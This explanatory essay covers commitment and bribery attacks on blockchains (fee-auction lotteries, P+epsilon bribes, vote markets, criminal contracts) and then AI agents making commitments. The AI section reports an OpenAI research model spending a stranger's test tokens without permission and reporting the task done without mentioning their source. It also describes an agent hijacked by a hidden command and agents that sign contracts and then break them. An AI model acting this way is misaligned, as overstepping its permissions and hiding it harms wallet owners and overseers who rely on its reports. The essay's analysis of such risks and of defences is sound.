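They also prove that a game which is resilient when several players can commit stays resilient when fewer can. The reverse is false, since in one of their three-player examples no single commitment changes the outcome but two together do. A designer who checks a contract against one attacker at a time can therefore miss an attack that depends on a second player's ability to commit.

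### Getting a place in a block for almost nothing

Ethereum users who want a transaction in the next block pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and can add a tip for the block producer. When the block can't fit every transaction, those with the highest tips get in. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how one user could turn this auction into a lottery.

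Suppose three users want two places, and a place is worth 60 to the first user, 100 to the second and 110 to the third after the base fee. Each knows the others' values. In the ordinary auction, the second and third users each tip just over 60. Now suppose the third user commits first, to tip almost nothing if the other two commit to tipping even less, and to bid as usual otherwise. If they agree, she gets one place and they have an equal chance of getting the other.

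| | Ordinary auction | After the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| User with value 60 | 0 | 30 on average |
| User with value 100 | 40 | 50 on average |
| User with value 110 | 50 | 110 |
| Block producer's tips | 120 | almost 0 |

Both other users do better by agreeing. All three users gain at the block producer's expense, so the arrangement is closer to a cartel than to extortion. The total gain falls from 210 to 190 because the second place sometimes goes to the user who values it least.

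The user with the value of 60 could also lead, by committing to tip just over 100 if the others refuse to share a lottery. Carrying out that threat would cost him 40, but it would leave the others with 0 and 10. They would rather accept the lottery, which gives them 50 and 55 on average.

Landis and Schwartzbach claim that with many users the attack almost always works if values are spread evenly from zero upwards and users outnumber places by less than 53%. This claim appears too strong. Suppose 150 users with values spread evenly between 0 and 150 want 100 places. The auction price is about 50, so the keenest user gains 100 in the auction. A lottery gives her a two-thirds chance of a place she values at 150, which is also worth 100. Offering free places to the keenest users doesn't help, because it worsens the odds for everyone else in the lottery. Whether the attack works therefore depends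 on small random differences between the values. It is more likely to work when even the least interested user values a place quite highly.

Their model also gives the block producer no chance to respond, though a producer could commit first to ignoring any tip below a minimum. Deploying a contract also requires a place in a block, which costs about as much as the place the user originally wanted. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, suggest avoiding this problem by using one contract for many blocks or deploying it on a cheaper blockchain. They add that a reputation or a deposit could replace the contract if it made the threat believable.

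Block producers could also use commitments against users. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, compare successive block producers to ice-lolly sellers along a boardwalk. Suppose including a trade is worth 100 to a trader, and each block she waits costs her 5% of that. The first producer can normally charge only about 5, because she could get 95 by waiting for a second producer who charged nothing. But he can commit to charging nothing if any later producer asks for less than 100. Later producers then can't win her business by undercutting him, so they have no reason to try, and he can charge her the full 100.

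This equilibrium is delicate. The trader gets nothing whether she pays or not, and the later producers also get nothing either way, though small payments could give them a reason to go along. A real trader could also wait until the producers whose turns are already known have taken them, or use another exchange. Landis and Schwartzbach think nobody could deploy the attack today, partly because of limits on what blockchain programs can do.

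### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Suppose an oracle relies on a vote, and each voter earns 10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A voter who expects the others to tell the truth does best by telling it too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that breaks this arrangement. The briber promises 11 to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority.

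| | Vote truthfully | Vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 10 | 11, from the briber |
| Falsehood wins | 0 | 10 |

Voting falsely now pays more whatever the others do. If all the voters follow the money, the falsehood wins and the briber owes nothing.

An ordinary bribe costs money when it succeeds. The Ethereum Foundation's history of its research (2016) gives an example in which bribing two players to change their moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma costs 6. Miller's briber only needs to convince the voters that he would pay if he lost. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can vote falsely and lose, so he has to lock 5,500 in a contract, and he gets it all back if he wins.

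The obvious repair is to require a deposit from each voter and fine those in the minority, with larger fines when the vote is close. Buterin credits it to Paul Sztorc. If the fine in a close vote is 200, the briber has to promise more than 210 to each false voter and lock over 105,000. Fewer people can afford to offer such a bribe, though it still costs nothing if it works.

Another repair would have voters in each round decide who deserved a reward in the previous one, so that the briber had to corrupt every future round too. But if voters expect him to win some later round, they have a reason to obey him now. Buterin also considers having voters cheat the briber together. If just over half vote truthfully and the rest vote falsely, the true answer wins and the group collects both the ordinary rewards and the bribes. But each truthful voter would earn more by switching sides.

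Bitcoin has a similar weakness. In 2015, miners earned 25 bitcoin per block if they worked on the version of the blockchain that prevailed. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoin to miners who worked on a rival version if that version lost. Buterin (2015) argued in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attack on such a system costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed. But he conceded that Bitcoin had survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt their chances.

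Voters and miners may also care about the future of the system they work for. Suppose a voter holds tokens worth 1,000, and a false result would halve their value. If she expects the truth to win, voting falsely earns her only 1 extra, but she loses 500 if her vote changes the result. She should refuse unless the chance of changing it is below 0.2%. A holder with a quarter of the votes would be hard to bribe on these terms, but a small holder would be easy to bribe because her vote will almost never change the result. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, makes the same argument about miners. Each small miner has little effect on whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the harm if it does. Spreading power among many small participants, which people usually regard as a protection, can therefore make it cheaper to bribe a majority.

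### Markets for votes

Some people already sell their votes openly. Curve, an exchange on Ethereum, lets people who lock its tokens vote on which of its trading pools should receive newly issued tokens. Since 2021, projects that want more tokens for their own pools have paid these voters through sites such as Votium. The payments, which participants themselves call bribes, totaled tens of millions of dollars in 2022. The buyers pay whether or not they get the result they want.

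Buying votes can cost far less than buying the tokens that confer them. In April 2025, a user of LobbyFi, a site where token holders rent out their voting power, paid 5 ether (about $10,000 at the time) for the votes attached to roughly 19 million Arbitrum tokens in a committee election. The tokens were worth about $6.5 million.

These markets at least leave a public record. In 2018, Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described a "Dark DAO", an organisation run by code that would buy votes in secret. Secure hardware would let each member prove to the organisation that they would vote as instructed, without revealing this to anyone else. Outsiders could not tell how many votes it controlled, or even whether it existed.

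### Contracts that pay for crimes

*The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) studies criminal smart contracts, which offer a reward for crimes such as leaking secret documents, stealing a cryptographic key or committing arson. The person offering the reward and the one earning it don't have to know or trust each other. Without such a contract, they might rely on a middleman or a reputation system, and police often infiltrate both.

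To work, a contract of this kind must be what Juels and colleagues call commission-fair, which means roughly that either the crime takes place and the criminal gets paid, or neither happens. This is harder to achieve than a fair exchange. If a contract rewards anyone who hands over a company's secret key, the company can cancel the key and then claim the reward itself, so the intended victim profits and the buyer gets a worthless key. Juels and colleagues argue that more careful designs can prevent this, and they urge blockchain developers to prepare countermeasures.

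For physical crimes, the contract would also need an oracle to report that the crime had occurred. Soon after Augur, a betting market on Ethereum, opened in July 2018, users set up bets on whether named public figures would die. Such a bet can in principle reward a killer, an idea from a mid-1990s essay. But almost nobody put money on these bets, and there is no known case of anyone acting on one.

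### Coercion in practice

Well-documented cases of an extortionist binding himself with a smart contract are hard to find. One of the closest came after the theft from The DAO in June 2016. While developers were asking miners to block the attacker's transactions, someone claiming to speak for the attacker promised that a smart contract would share 1 million ether and 100 bitcoin among miners who refused. Nobody verified this person's link to the attacker, and no such contract appeared.

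Demands after thefts are much more common, but they rarely rely on code. In November 2023, an attacker took about $48 million from the exchange KyberSwap. The company offered to let him keep 10% if he returned the rest. He instead demanded control of the company, its governing organisation and all its assets, and set a deadline of December 10. In return, he promised to buy out the executives, double the employees' salaries and repay half of what some users had lost. Kyber refused and later compensated users itself. In February 2025, US prosecutors charged Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, with the theft and attempted extortion.

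The Kyber attacker made his demand in a message on the blockchain, and nothing bound him to keep his side of the bargain. He was only threatening to keep money he already had, which Schelling would have called a warning, so he didn't need a contract to be believed. His promises were much harder to believe. A contract could have bound him to release the stolen money once he received control of Kyber's governing organisation, but not to run the company well or raise anyone's pay. A year earlier, the Mango Markets attacker had more success with a simpler demand, which the token holders voted to accept.

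Ransomware is similar. Criminals encrypt a victim's files and sell the key, and they lose nothing by withholding it. It is harder to convince victims that payment will get the files back, so many rely on a reputation for honouring deals. One likely reason for the lack of coercive contracts, then, is that most extortionists choose threats they would be willing to carry out anyway.

A deposit would also expose an extortionist to new risks. Investigators can trace it, and the issuer can freeze it if it is in stablecoins. If the victim doesn't understand the contract, the extortionist must either carry out a costly attack or lose his deposit. The harm he threatens usually happens outside the blockchain, so he needs an oracle that will report honestly on a crime. Someone with the skill to write such a contract can probably earn more by finding flaws in other people's contracts. Some cases may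 also have gone unreported, since a successful threat leaves only a payment behind and the victim has reasons to keep quiet.

### Defences

**Committing first.** In the first section's example, an extortionist demands 50 and will otherwise cause 80 of damage. His victim can protect herself by locking a deposit that she will lose if anyone proves she has paid an extortionist. With a deposit of 40, meeting the demand would cost her 90, so she would refuse. But the extortionist could cut his demand to 30, making her total cost 70, and she would pay. To rule out every demand, the deposit has to be at least as large as the damage, here 80. The contract should destroy most of the deposit instead of giving it to whoever provides the proof, because the extortionist could provide the proof himself.

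The victim's deposit works only if the attacker learns of it before he commits. If he has already bound himself to attack, her commitment guarantees the damage. Landis and Schwartzbach reach the same conclusion about the lottery for places in a block. Users who don't want to take part can defeat it by committing to refuse, but only if they do so before the attacker's contract is in place. Even with a deposit, the victim might still pay in some way that no one can prove. Some governments commit by law not to pay. North Carolina and Florida, for example, have banned public bodies from paying ransomware demands.

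A third party can sometimes protect the target of a threat. In Landis and Schwartzbach's game with three players, the first threatens the second with a move that would let the third decide the outcome. The threat works because the third player would prefer an outcome that is bad for the second. If the third player commits beforehand to choosing something milder, the second can ignore the threat, and all three end up where they would have been without any contracts. The third player can't help by committing last, because by then he would only be giving up his preferred outcome.

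A briber who can't check how someone voted has no reason to pay her, which is why most countries use secret ballots. In 2019 Buterin proposed a version for blockchains, known as MACI, in which voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator. A voter can secretly replace her voting key and then show a briber a vote made with the old key, but the coordinator will ignore that vote. The coordinator proves that the count is correct without publishing the individual votes.

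The coordinator can still read the votes, so a briber might pay him instead. Voters can also get around the secrecy by letting the briber's hardware control their keys from the start, as in a Dark DAO. People who vote on behalf of others should arguably do so in public. Secrecy does little against extortion, because the extortionist knows whether he has been paid.

A victim can refuse on principle to give in to threats, as Kyber did, without locking a deposit. In the example, refusing costs her 80 and paying costs her 50. The extra 30 is worth spending if it prevents, on average, more than 0.6 further demands of 50. A company that criminals might target repeatedly therefore has a good reason to refuse, provided they learn that it refused, but someone who expects only one threat has much less reason.

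The policy also requires people to agree on what counts as a threat. A responder who rejects any offer backed by a commitment takes away the proposer's reason to commit. But a responder who rejects any offer below 5 coins as coercion gets nothing from a proposer who offers 4 and thinks that is generous.

Landis and Schwartzbach suggest removing the advantage of going first by having blockchains hold the lottery for places themselves, so users would gain nothing by forcing one. But the system would need accurate information about how much each user values each place, and users might lie. A designer can also look for a resilient game, such as Schwartzbach's escrow, although resilience is hard to check with more than two players.

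Even a resilient game protects only against threats that use the game's own moves. Suppose the seller of the crate uses Schwartzbach's escrow but demands an extra 30 on the blockchain. She locks 50 in another contract and loses it if the escrow pays her but the buyer hasn't paid the extra 30. Selling at the agreed price would then leave her 10 worse off than not selling, so she will keep the crate unless he pays the extra. The buyer is better off paying because he still gains 20.

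The escrow does limit how much she can demand. If the buyer refuses, he gets his money back, so he will never pay more than the 50 he hoped to gain from the trade. The design that burns both traders' deposits allows much larger demands, since a buyer who has the crate can demand almost all of the 170 that the seller would lose if he refused to confirm.

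## Judging commitments made by AI agents

A blockchain checks that a transaction has a valid signature, but not whether a person made it. An AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision) can therefore use every contract described so far. It can lock a deposit, open a dispute or threaten another party. Anyone who relies on its promise still has to check the code, the keys and the oracle. They also have to check whether the agent had the authority to make the promise, and what would stop a copy of the agent from doing what the original promised not to do.

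### Wallets, payments and registries

In their paper on AI agents, Marino and Juels list many tools that developers have built for agents that use cryptocurrency. Coinbase's AgentKit lets an agent manage a wallet and deploy contracts. ElizaOS is a framework for building such agents, including one that launches and promotes tokens. Marino and Juels say the number of agents using cryptocurrency has exploded, but give no count.

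The open standard x402 lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins. Another, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from a consortium of payment companies, covers purchases that an agent makes for a user, who signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy. Paying on the spot doesn't commit an agent to anything afterwards, so an agent making a promise still needs an escrow or a deposit. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, would create public registries of agents' identities and of feedback from their past clients, to help strangers decide which agents to trust.

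Agents with wallets have already made expensive mistakes. Marino and Juels describe one called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. A penalty can't deter accidental breaches, so someone dealing with an error-prone agent should prefer a contract that pays them the forfeited deposit to one that destroys it.

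### Whose money, and on whose authority

The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked a research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model could deploy contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers test Ethereum programs with tokens that have no market value, but it had no tokens for the fees and no permission to spend from wallets it might find. On June 26, 2026, it deployed a smart contract using tokens from someone else's wallet to pay the fees. It then reported that it had finished the task but didn't mention where the tokens came from.

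According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026), the model's recorded reasoning included the question of whether using the money was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned", since the wallet's secret was public and the tokens were worthless. OpenAI concluded that a model might go ahead without the owner's permission because it has decided for itself that harm is unlikely.

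OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25 and disclosed it with six others on October 15. The company says it has added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that nobody has identified the wallet's owner and that OpenAI did not publish the amount.

The sum was trivial, but the signature was valid, so the contract went live just as it would have with the owner's consent. An agent could bind its own operator in the same way. Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a wallet containing 20,000, and the agent, without the company's approval, locks 10,000 of it to back a promise to buy from only one supplier for a year. If the company buys elsewhere, the contract will still take the 10,000. A court may later decide that the promise did not bind the company, but that helps only if somebody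 can recover the money.

The supplier is also at risk, because a company that never agreed to the promise has a good reason to ask a court or a stablecoin issuer to undo the penalty. If the deposit belonged to a third party, as on Sepolia, that party has an even stronger claim. The supplier should ask for a statement, signed with the company's own key, that names the contract, the deposit and how long the promise lasts. An AP2 mandate does something similar for purchases.

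A wallet that needs a person's signature as well as the agent's would also help, provided the person understands the request, which Drift's council did not. Marino and Juels warn that agents might learn to get careless approval from the people meant to supervise them.

### Experiments with agents that make contracts

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Before each game, one agent could propose a contract that moved reward between the agents depending on what they did. The contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. Each agent could still act as it liked, and the transfers followed automatically.

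In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table gives one player's reward.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

The contract changes each player's better choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players prefer to sign because each then gets −1 instead of −2.

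Christoffersen and colleagues prove more generally that if the agents can observe everything that happens in the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. But the same proof implies that the agent who proposes the contract gets the entire gain. In the example, the contract raises the total from −4 to −2. The proposer can add a fee of 1 that the other player pays on signing. The other player then ends up with −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer ends up with 0.

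Sun and colleagues cite this work as showing that learning agents could settle on contracts that leave everyone but the proposer with almost nothing. The theoretical result depends on one agent having the only chance to make an offer. If the other player could refuse and propose different terms, it would have more bargaining power.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents don't do it. A contract lets the agents that eat apples give part of their reward to another agent for cleaning. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents did about as well as a single controller running all of them, and sometimes better. With ordinary training, they came close to the best possible result in several games.

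In these games an agent can't break a contract, because the contract directly changes the agent's reward. The results therefore concern whether agents find contracts worth making, not whether a contract would hold despite bribed block producers, false oracle data or a court order.

#### Contracts between language models

In *Get It Cooperating* (2024), Yan, Jiang and colleagues gave language models similar contracts, which the experiment's own code enforced. The main tests used GPT-4 agents. Flashbots, the company behind MEV-Boost, sponsored the work.

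| Game | Runs | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Investing in a shared fund | 10 | 60 | 84 |
| Harvesting apples that grow back | 5 of each kind | 10.32 | 13.72 |

The figure of 60 for the Prisoner's Dilemma is doubtful. In Yan and colleagues' sample game, two shops earn 20 each if both set a low price and 10 each if both set a high one. If only one sets a high price, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing. The most they can earn together is 40, so on these payoffs the improvement would be 100%, not the reported 200%.

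In the sample, GPT-4 also proposed that a shop which set a high price should pay the other 15. This penalty was large enough, because a shop that broke the agreement would earn 30 but keep only 15, instead of the 20 it would earn by complying. Any penalty above 10 would work. But GPT-4 wrongly concluded that it should set a low price even if the other shop refused the contract. Without a contract, the high price always earns more. GPT-4 seems to have misread which shop would earn the 30.

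In the harvesting game, four players pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. With contracts that penalised picking in sparse areas, the apples lasted an average of 18 rounds instead of 13. Yet GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to such a contract, picked in sparse areas anyway and incurred the penalty. Flashbots' summary of the project, *FRP-38*, takes their willingness to sign as evidence that GPT-4 is "pro-social". Their behaviour could equally mean that they failed to take account of a contract they had just accepted. Agents also did worse when they could choose more of the terms, such as whom to include and how long the contract would last.

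*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts in code with contracts in ordinary language, using terms the agents negotiate themselves. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each has chips of only one of these colours to pay for its moves. A player can promise to pay for the other's move onto a certain colour and later refuse. Six language models played on 80 boards, each model against a copy of itself.

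Without contracts, the players failed to keep 32% of these promises on average. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, one of the smaller models. When the contract was written in code, the game moved the chips automatically, and a player who had too few chips to pay scored zero. When it was written in ordinary language, another AI model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

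| Contract, on boards where each player needs the other | Games in which both players finish |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| In code | 79% |
| In ordinary language | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues found that the judging model was highly accurate, so vague terms and bad rulings do not seem to explain the poor result for contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few to finish the game, so the players still had to make further deals. Players with a contract in ordinary language proposed about half as many of these deals as players with the other kind, and when they turned one down, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary.

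The results only partly support the prediction that the stronger party takes the gain. On boards where one player could finish alone, contracts in code raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The terms were more lopsided when the contracts divided points instead of squares. On 39% of such boards (74% for the two Qwen models), only one player received points from the other.

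Most of the six models played each board only once under each type of contract. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may bargain harder. Agents in an open market will also meet models from other developers. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark covering four social dilemmas and four families of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, studies groups that mix different models.

#### Testing with real money

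Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperation between AI systems too often assumes that a trusted mediator runs the game, or that agents can confirm which program their opponents are using. On blockchains, people have spent years attacking such assumptions for profit. Block producers, who act as mediators, exploit what they see. Users submit false information, and one user can pose as many users. Sun and colleagues therefore want researchers to test cooperative agents on commitment devices already in use, where opponents have a financial reason to cheat.

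The experiments above support this argument, since they all assumed perfect enforcement. An agent that learned to cooperate under those conditions had no reason to learn to check whether a validator's deposit is large enough. But using real money limits what researchers can try, because bystanders can lose theirs. Even on a test network, OpenAI's model found somebody else's wallet to spend from. Employees of Flashbots, the Ethereum Foundation and a cryptocurrency investment firm helped write the paper, and all three organizations would benefit if AI researchers adopted their technology.

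### Whether promises are easier to believe than threats

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay written in 2020 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that in a world with several powerful AI systems and no authority over them, the systems would find it easier to make credible promises than credible threats. To show that it will do what it says, a system would usually have to let others examine its design and history, which takes them effort. A trading partner has a reason to make that effort, while the target of a threat would prefer not to. The essay compares this with human law, under which a kidnapper could not hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill a hostage.

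The essay makes an exception for "dumber mechanisms", such as an automatic system for nuclear retaliation. These suit destructive threats but may be too crude for a complicated trade.

Smart contracts make this exception much larger because they enforce terms without anyone judging whether those terms are acceptable. A kidnapper can deploy one without a lawyer's help or a court's approval. The target can easily read it, and will probably want to if the threatened harm is serious. But the exception doesn't cover every threat, and simple code also suits many promises. In both cases, its suitability depends on whether the facts that decide the penalty appear on the blockchain.

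| What the agent commits to | What decides the penalty | Can the code tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying 500 for a file with a known hash | Whether the file arrived | Yes |
| Delivering an accurate translation | The quality of the work | No, an arbiter has to judge |
| Outbidding a rival in every auction on the blockchain unless she pays | Her payments and the agent's bids | Yes |
| Attacking a company's servers unless it pays | The payment and the attack | Only the payment, so it needs an oracle |

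Promises and threats about money are easy to enforce in code, but promises about the quality of work and threats of harm outside the blockchain are hard to enforce that way. The essay's claim therefore holds where someone has to interpret an agent's conduct or intentions, but not where the whole threat takes place on the blockchain.

People have rarely used coercive contracts, but some of the reasons may apply less to agents. When a person uses a contract to threaten someone, the victim may not understand it. An agent could write the contract with little effort, and the victim's agent could read it immediately. That would make the victim easier to threaten, unless her agent had already committed, in a way the attacker's agent could read, to refuse all such demands.

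### Copies, new accounts and other conduct

A contract applies to particular addresses, and an agent can use any number of addresses. Suppose an agent sells a company exclusive use of a dataset and locks a deposit of 10,000, which it will lose if its wallet receives payment for the same data from anyone else. The operator starts a second copy of the agent with a new wallet, and the copy sells the data to a rival for 8,000. The contract checks only the first wallet, so it returns the deposit.

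Sun and colleagues think checking identities is impractical here, because programs can acquire false identities more easily than people can. Wyse and colleagues say reputation may also be of little use if operators can start and stop agents at will. A registry can show that an agent has kept its promises for a year, but it doesn't stop the operator from registering another. According to the 2020 essay, a good record with small sums is weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones, since an agent that plans to cheat later also has a reason to be honest at first.

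The company could instead define the breach by its result, so that the agent loses its deposit if any rival obtains the data from anyone. This covers sales by copies of the agent, but the agent would also lose its deposit for a leak it did not cause. If the asset is a token, the contract can hold it so that no copy can sell it.

Copies of an agent can also make more promises than one bond can secure. Suppose an agent posts a bond of 10,000 with a registry, and ten customers each rely on it to secure a promise that the agent would gain 8,000 by breaking. The agent could break all ten promises at once, gaining 80,000 and losing 10,000. Each customer needs to know who else is relying on the same bond, or to insist on a separate one.

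Even an agent with a single wallet keeps some freedom. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that an automatic device doesn't remove the intelligent agent that set it up, and that agent can leave itself another way to cheat. An agent that has committed to a price can add a delivery charge. If it is much better at programming than the other party, it can write a contract with a flaw that only it can find.

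#### What trusted hardware adds

Trusted hardware can show the other party which program controls a wallet. The processor runs the program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It then signs the program's hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the program creates the wallet's key inside the sealed area, the operator can't sign for the agent or take its money. Marino and Juels report that a partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain project Oasis lets developers run agents this way.

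Such hardware can make a promise about conduct more believable. If a customer can confirm that the only program holding the key always pays refund claims below 500, she no longer has to wonder whether the operator will change his mind.

She still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have repeatedly broken chips of this kind in laboratory attacks, and an operator who keeps the machine on his own premises has plenty of time to try. He can also switch the machine off, feed the program false information about the outside world, or run another copy elsewhere under different rules.

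The signed statement also identifies a program without showing how it will behave. People can read a short set of refund rules and predict what it will do, but nobody can do that with a large AI model. A commenter on the 2020 essay suggested that an agent could use a blockchain to commit to one particular neural network, so that others could study that network's behaviour. Tests might still miss the rare case in which the agent gains most by cheating. If AIxbt had run on trusted hardware, the chip would still have signed the transfer that the attacker requested.

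Cryptographic proofs can show, without relying on a chip, that a given model produced a given output. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs were possible for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems in use instead monitored for breaches and punished them. Sun and colleagues note that this approach fails when a single breach can be extremely profitable, as it was for the Peraire-Bueno brothers.

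### Stopping an agent that does harm

Marino and Juels worry more about what agents might do with contracts than about whether agents' promises will hold. They illustrate three kinds of harm with an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and which then launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

- *Autonomy.* Nobody may be able to stop the agent or remove the contract, which can go on taking victims' money after the agent itself has stopped running.
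- *Anonymity.* Investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell that an agent wrote it.
- *Automaticity.* A contract that pays automatically lets the agent hire people who have no reason to trust it. It could use its profits to offer a reward for a crime, and the people who respond might not know that an AI system was paying them.

They propose testing agents for such behaviour before release, limiting their spending, requiring a human signature on their wallets and monitoring blockchains for signs of their activity. They also want kill switches in the contracts that agents deploy.

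Marino and Juels raise several objections to their own view. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can block money, and blockchains have reversed transactions, so the harm may be easier to stop than they suggest. Fears about AI errors and misaligned goals may be exaggerated, or developers may solve those problems. The harms may also be familiar blockchain crimes, committed by AI agents instead of people. They reply to this last objection that agents bring something new because they can operate in large numbers, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

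The objection about blocking money has the most evidence behind it. For example, Tether froze funds after the Binance theft, and the Arbitrum council seized stolen ether. But an agent can avoid both kinds of intervention by keeping its money in ether on Ethereum itself. The power to freeze or seize money also weakens honest commitments, because anyone who can take a criminal agent's money can also return an honest agent's forfeited deposit.

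A kill switch is a kind of escape hatch, so it has this drawback too. One compromise is a switch that stops an agent from making new commitments but leaves existing deposits where they are. That would protect the agent's customers, but it would not close a pyramid scheme that was already running. Closing one requires a switch in the contract itself, which an agent that intends to cause harm will not install. Kill switches are therefore most useful against agents that make honest mistakes, and against those whose developers control every contract they can deploy.

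### Working out whether the deposit is large enough

The size test used so far compares the gain from breach with the deposit. This test is enough only if the party is certain to lose the deposit after a breach. An agent makes that loss less certain when it uses copies, escape hatches or disputed authority.

Return to the agent that sold the data. Selling to the rival would bring in 8,000, and the deposit is 10,000. This time, suppose an oracle looks for sales by any account and has a 0.9 chance of recording one. If it does, the contract takes the deposit, but there is a 0.2 chance that someone later undoes the penalty. A court might order the company to repay it, for example, or the operator might recover it with a kill switch. The expected penalty is

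10,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 7,200.

Consider an AI agent that deposits 10,000 and can gain 8,000 by breaking its promise. If it has a 0.72 probability of losing the deposit when it does so, its expected loss is 7,200. Breaking the promise is therefore worth 800 on average, and the commitment fails even though the deposit is larger than the gain. To bind the agent, the deposit has to exceed 8,000/0.72, or about 11,111.

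The necessary deposit rises quickly as either chance gets worse.

| Chance that a breach is recorded | Penalty never undone | Undone 20% of the time | Undone 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,889 | 11,111 | 17,778 |
| 0.5 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |

Copies of the agent mainly affect the first column, the chance of detection. If the oracle can recognise the agent's known accounts but usually misses new ones, a supposed 0.9 chance of detection may really be 0.1, and no deposit the operator could afford would be enough. The company would then gain more from improving detection than from asking for a larger deposit.

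The two chances may also depend on the size of the deposit. An operator will spend up to 10,000 to recover a deposit of 10,000, so a larger deposit gives him more reason to hire lawyers or bribe whoever controls the escape hatch. The company should estimate the chance of reversal at the deposit it plans to ask for.

False accusations also weaken the commitment, because they make honesty less rewarding. Suppose the oracle has a 5% chance of wrongly recording a breach by an honest agent, and 20% of wrongful penalties are also reversed. The agent then expects to lose 4% of its deposit if it keeps its word and 72% if it breaks it. Only the 68% difference deters a breach, so the deposit must exceed 8,000/0.68, or about 11,765.

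The calculation also assumes that whoever makes the decision cares about the money. Suppose the operator rewards the agent for its sales and pays any penalties from another budget. A deposit of 12,000 would give only the operator a reason to prevent cheating, so if he is not watching, the agent may sell to the rival anyway. GPT-4's agents in the harvesting game faced penalties and sometimes incurred them anyway. Before relying on the deposit, the company should find out whether the operator reviews the agent's sales or has limited the agent so that it can't make a second sale without his approval.
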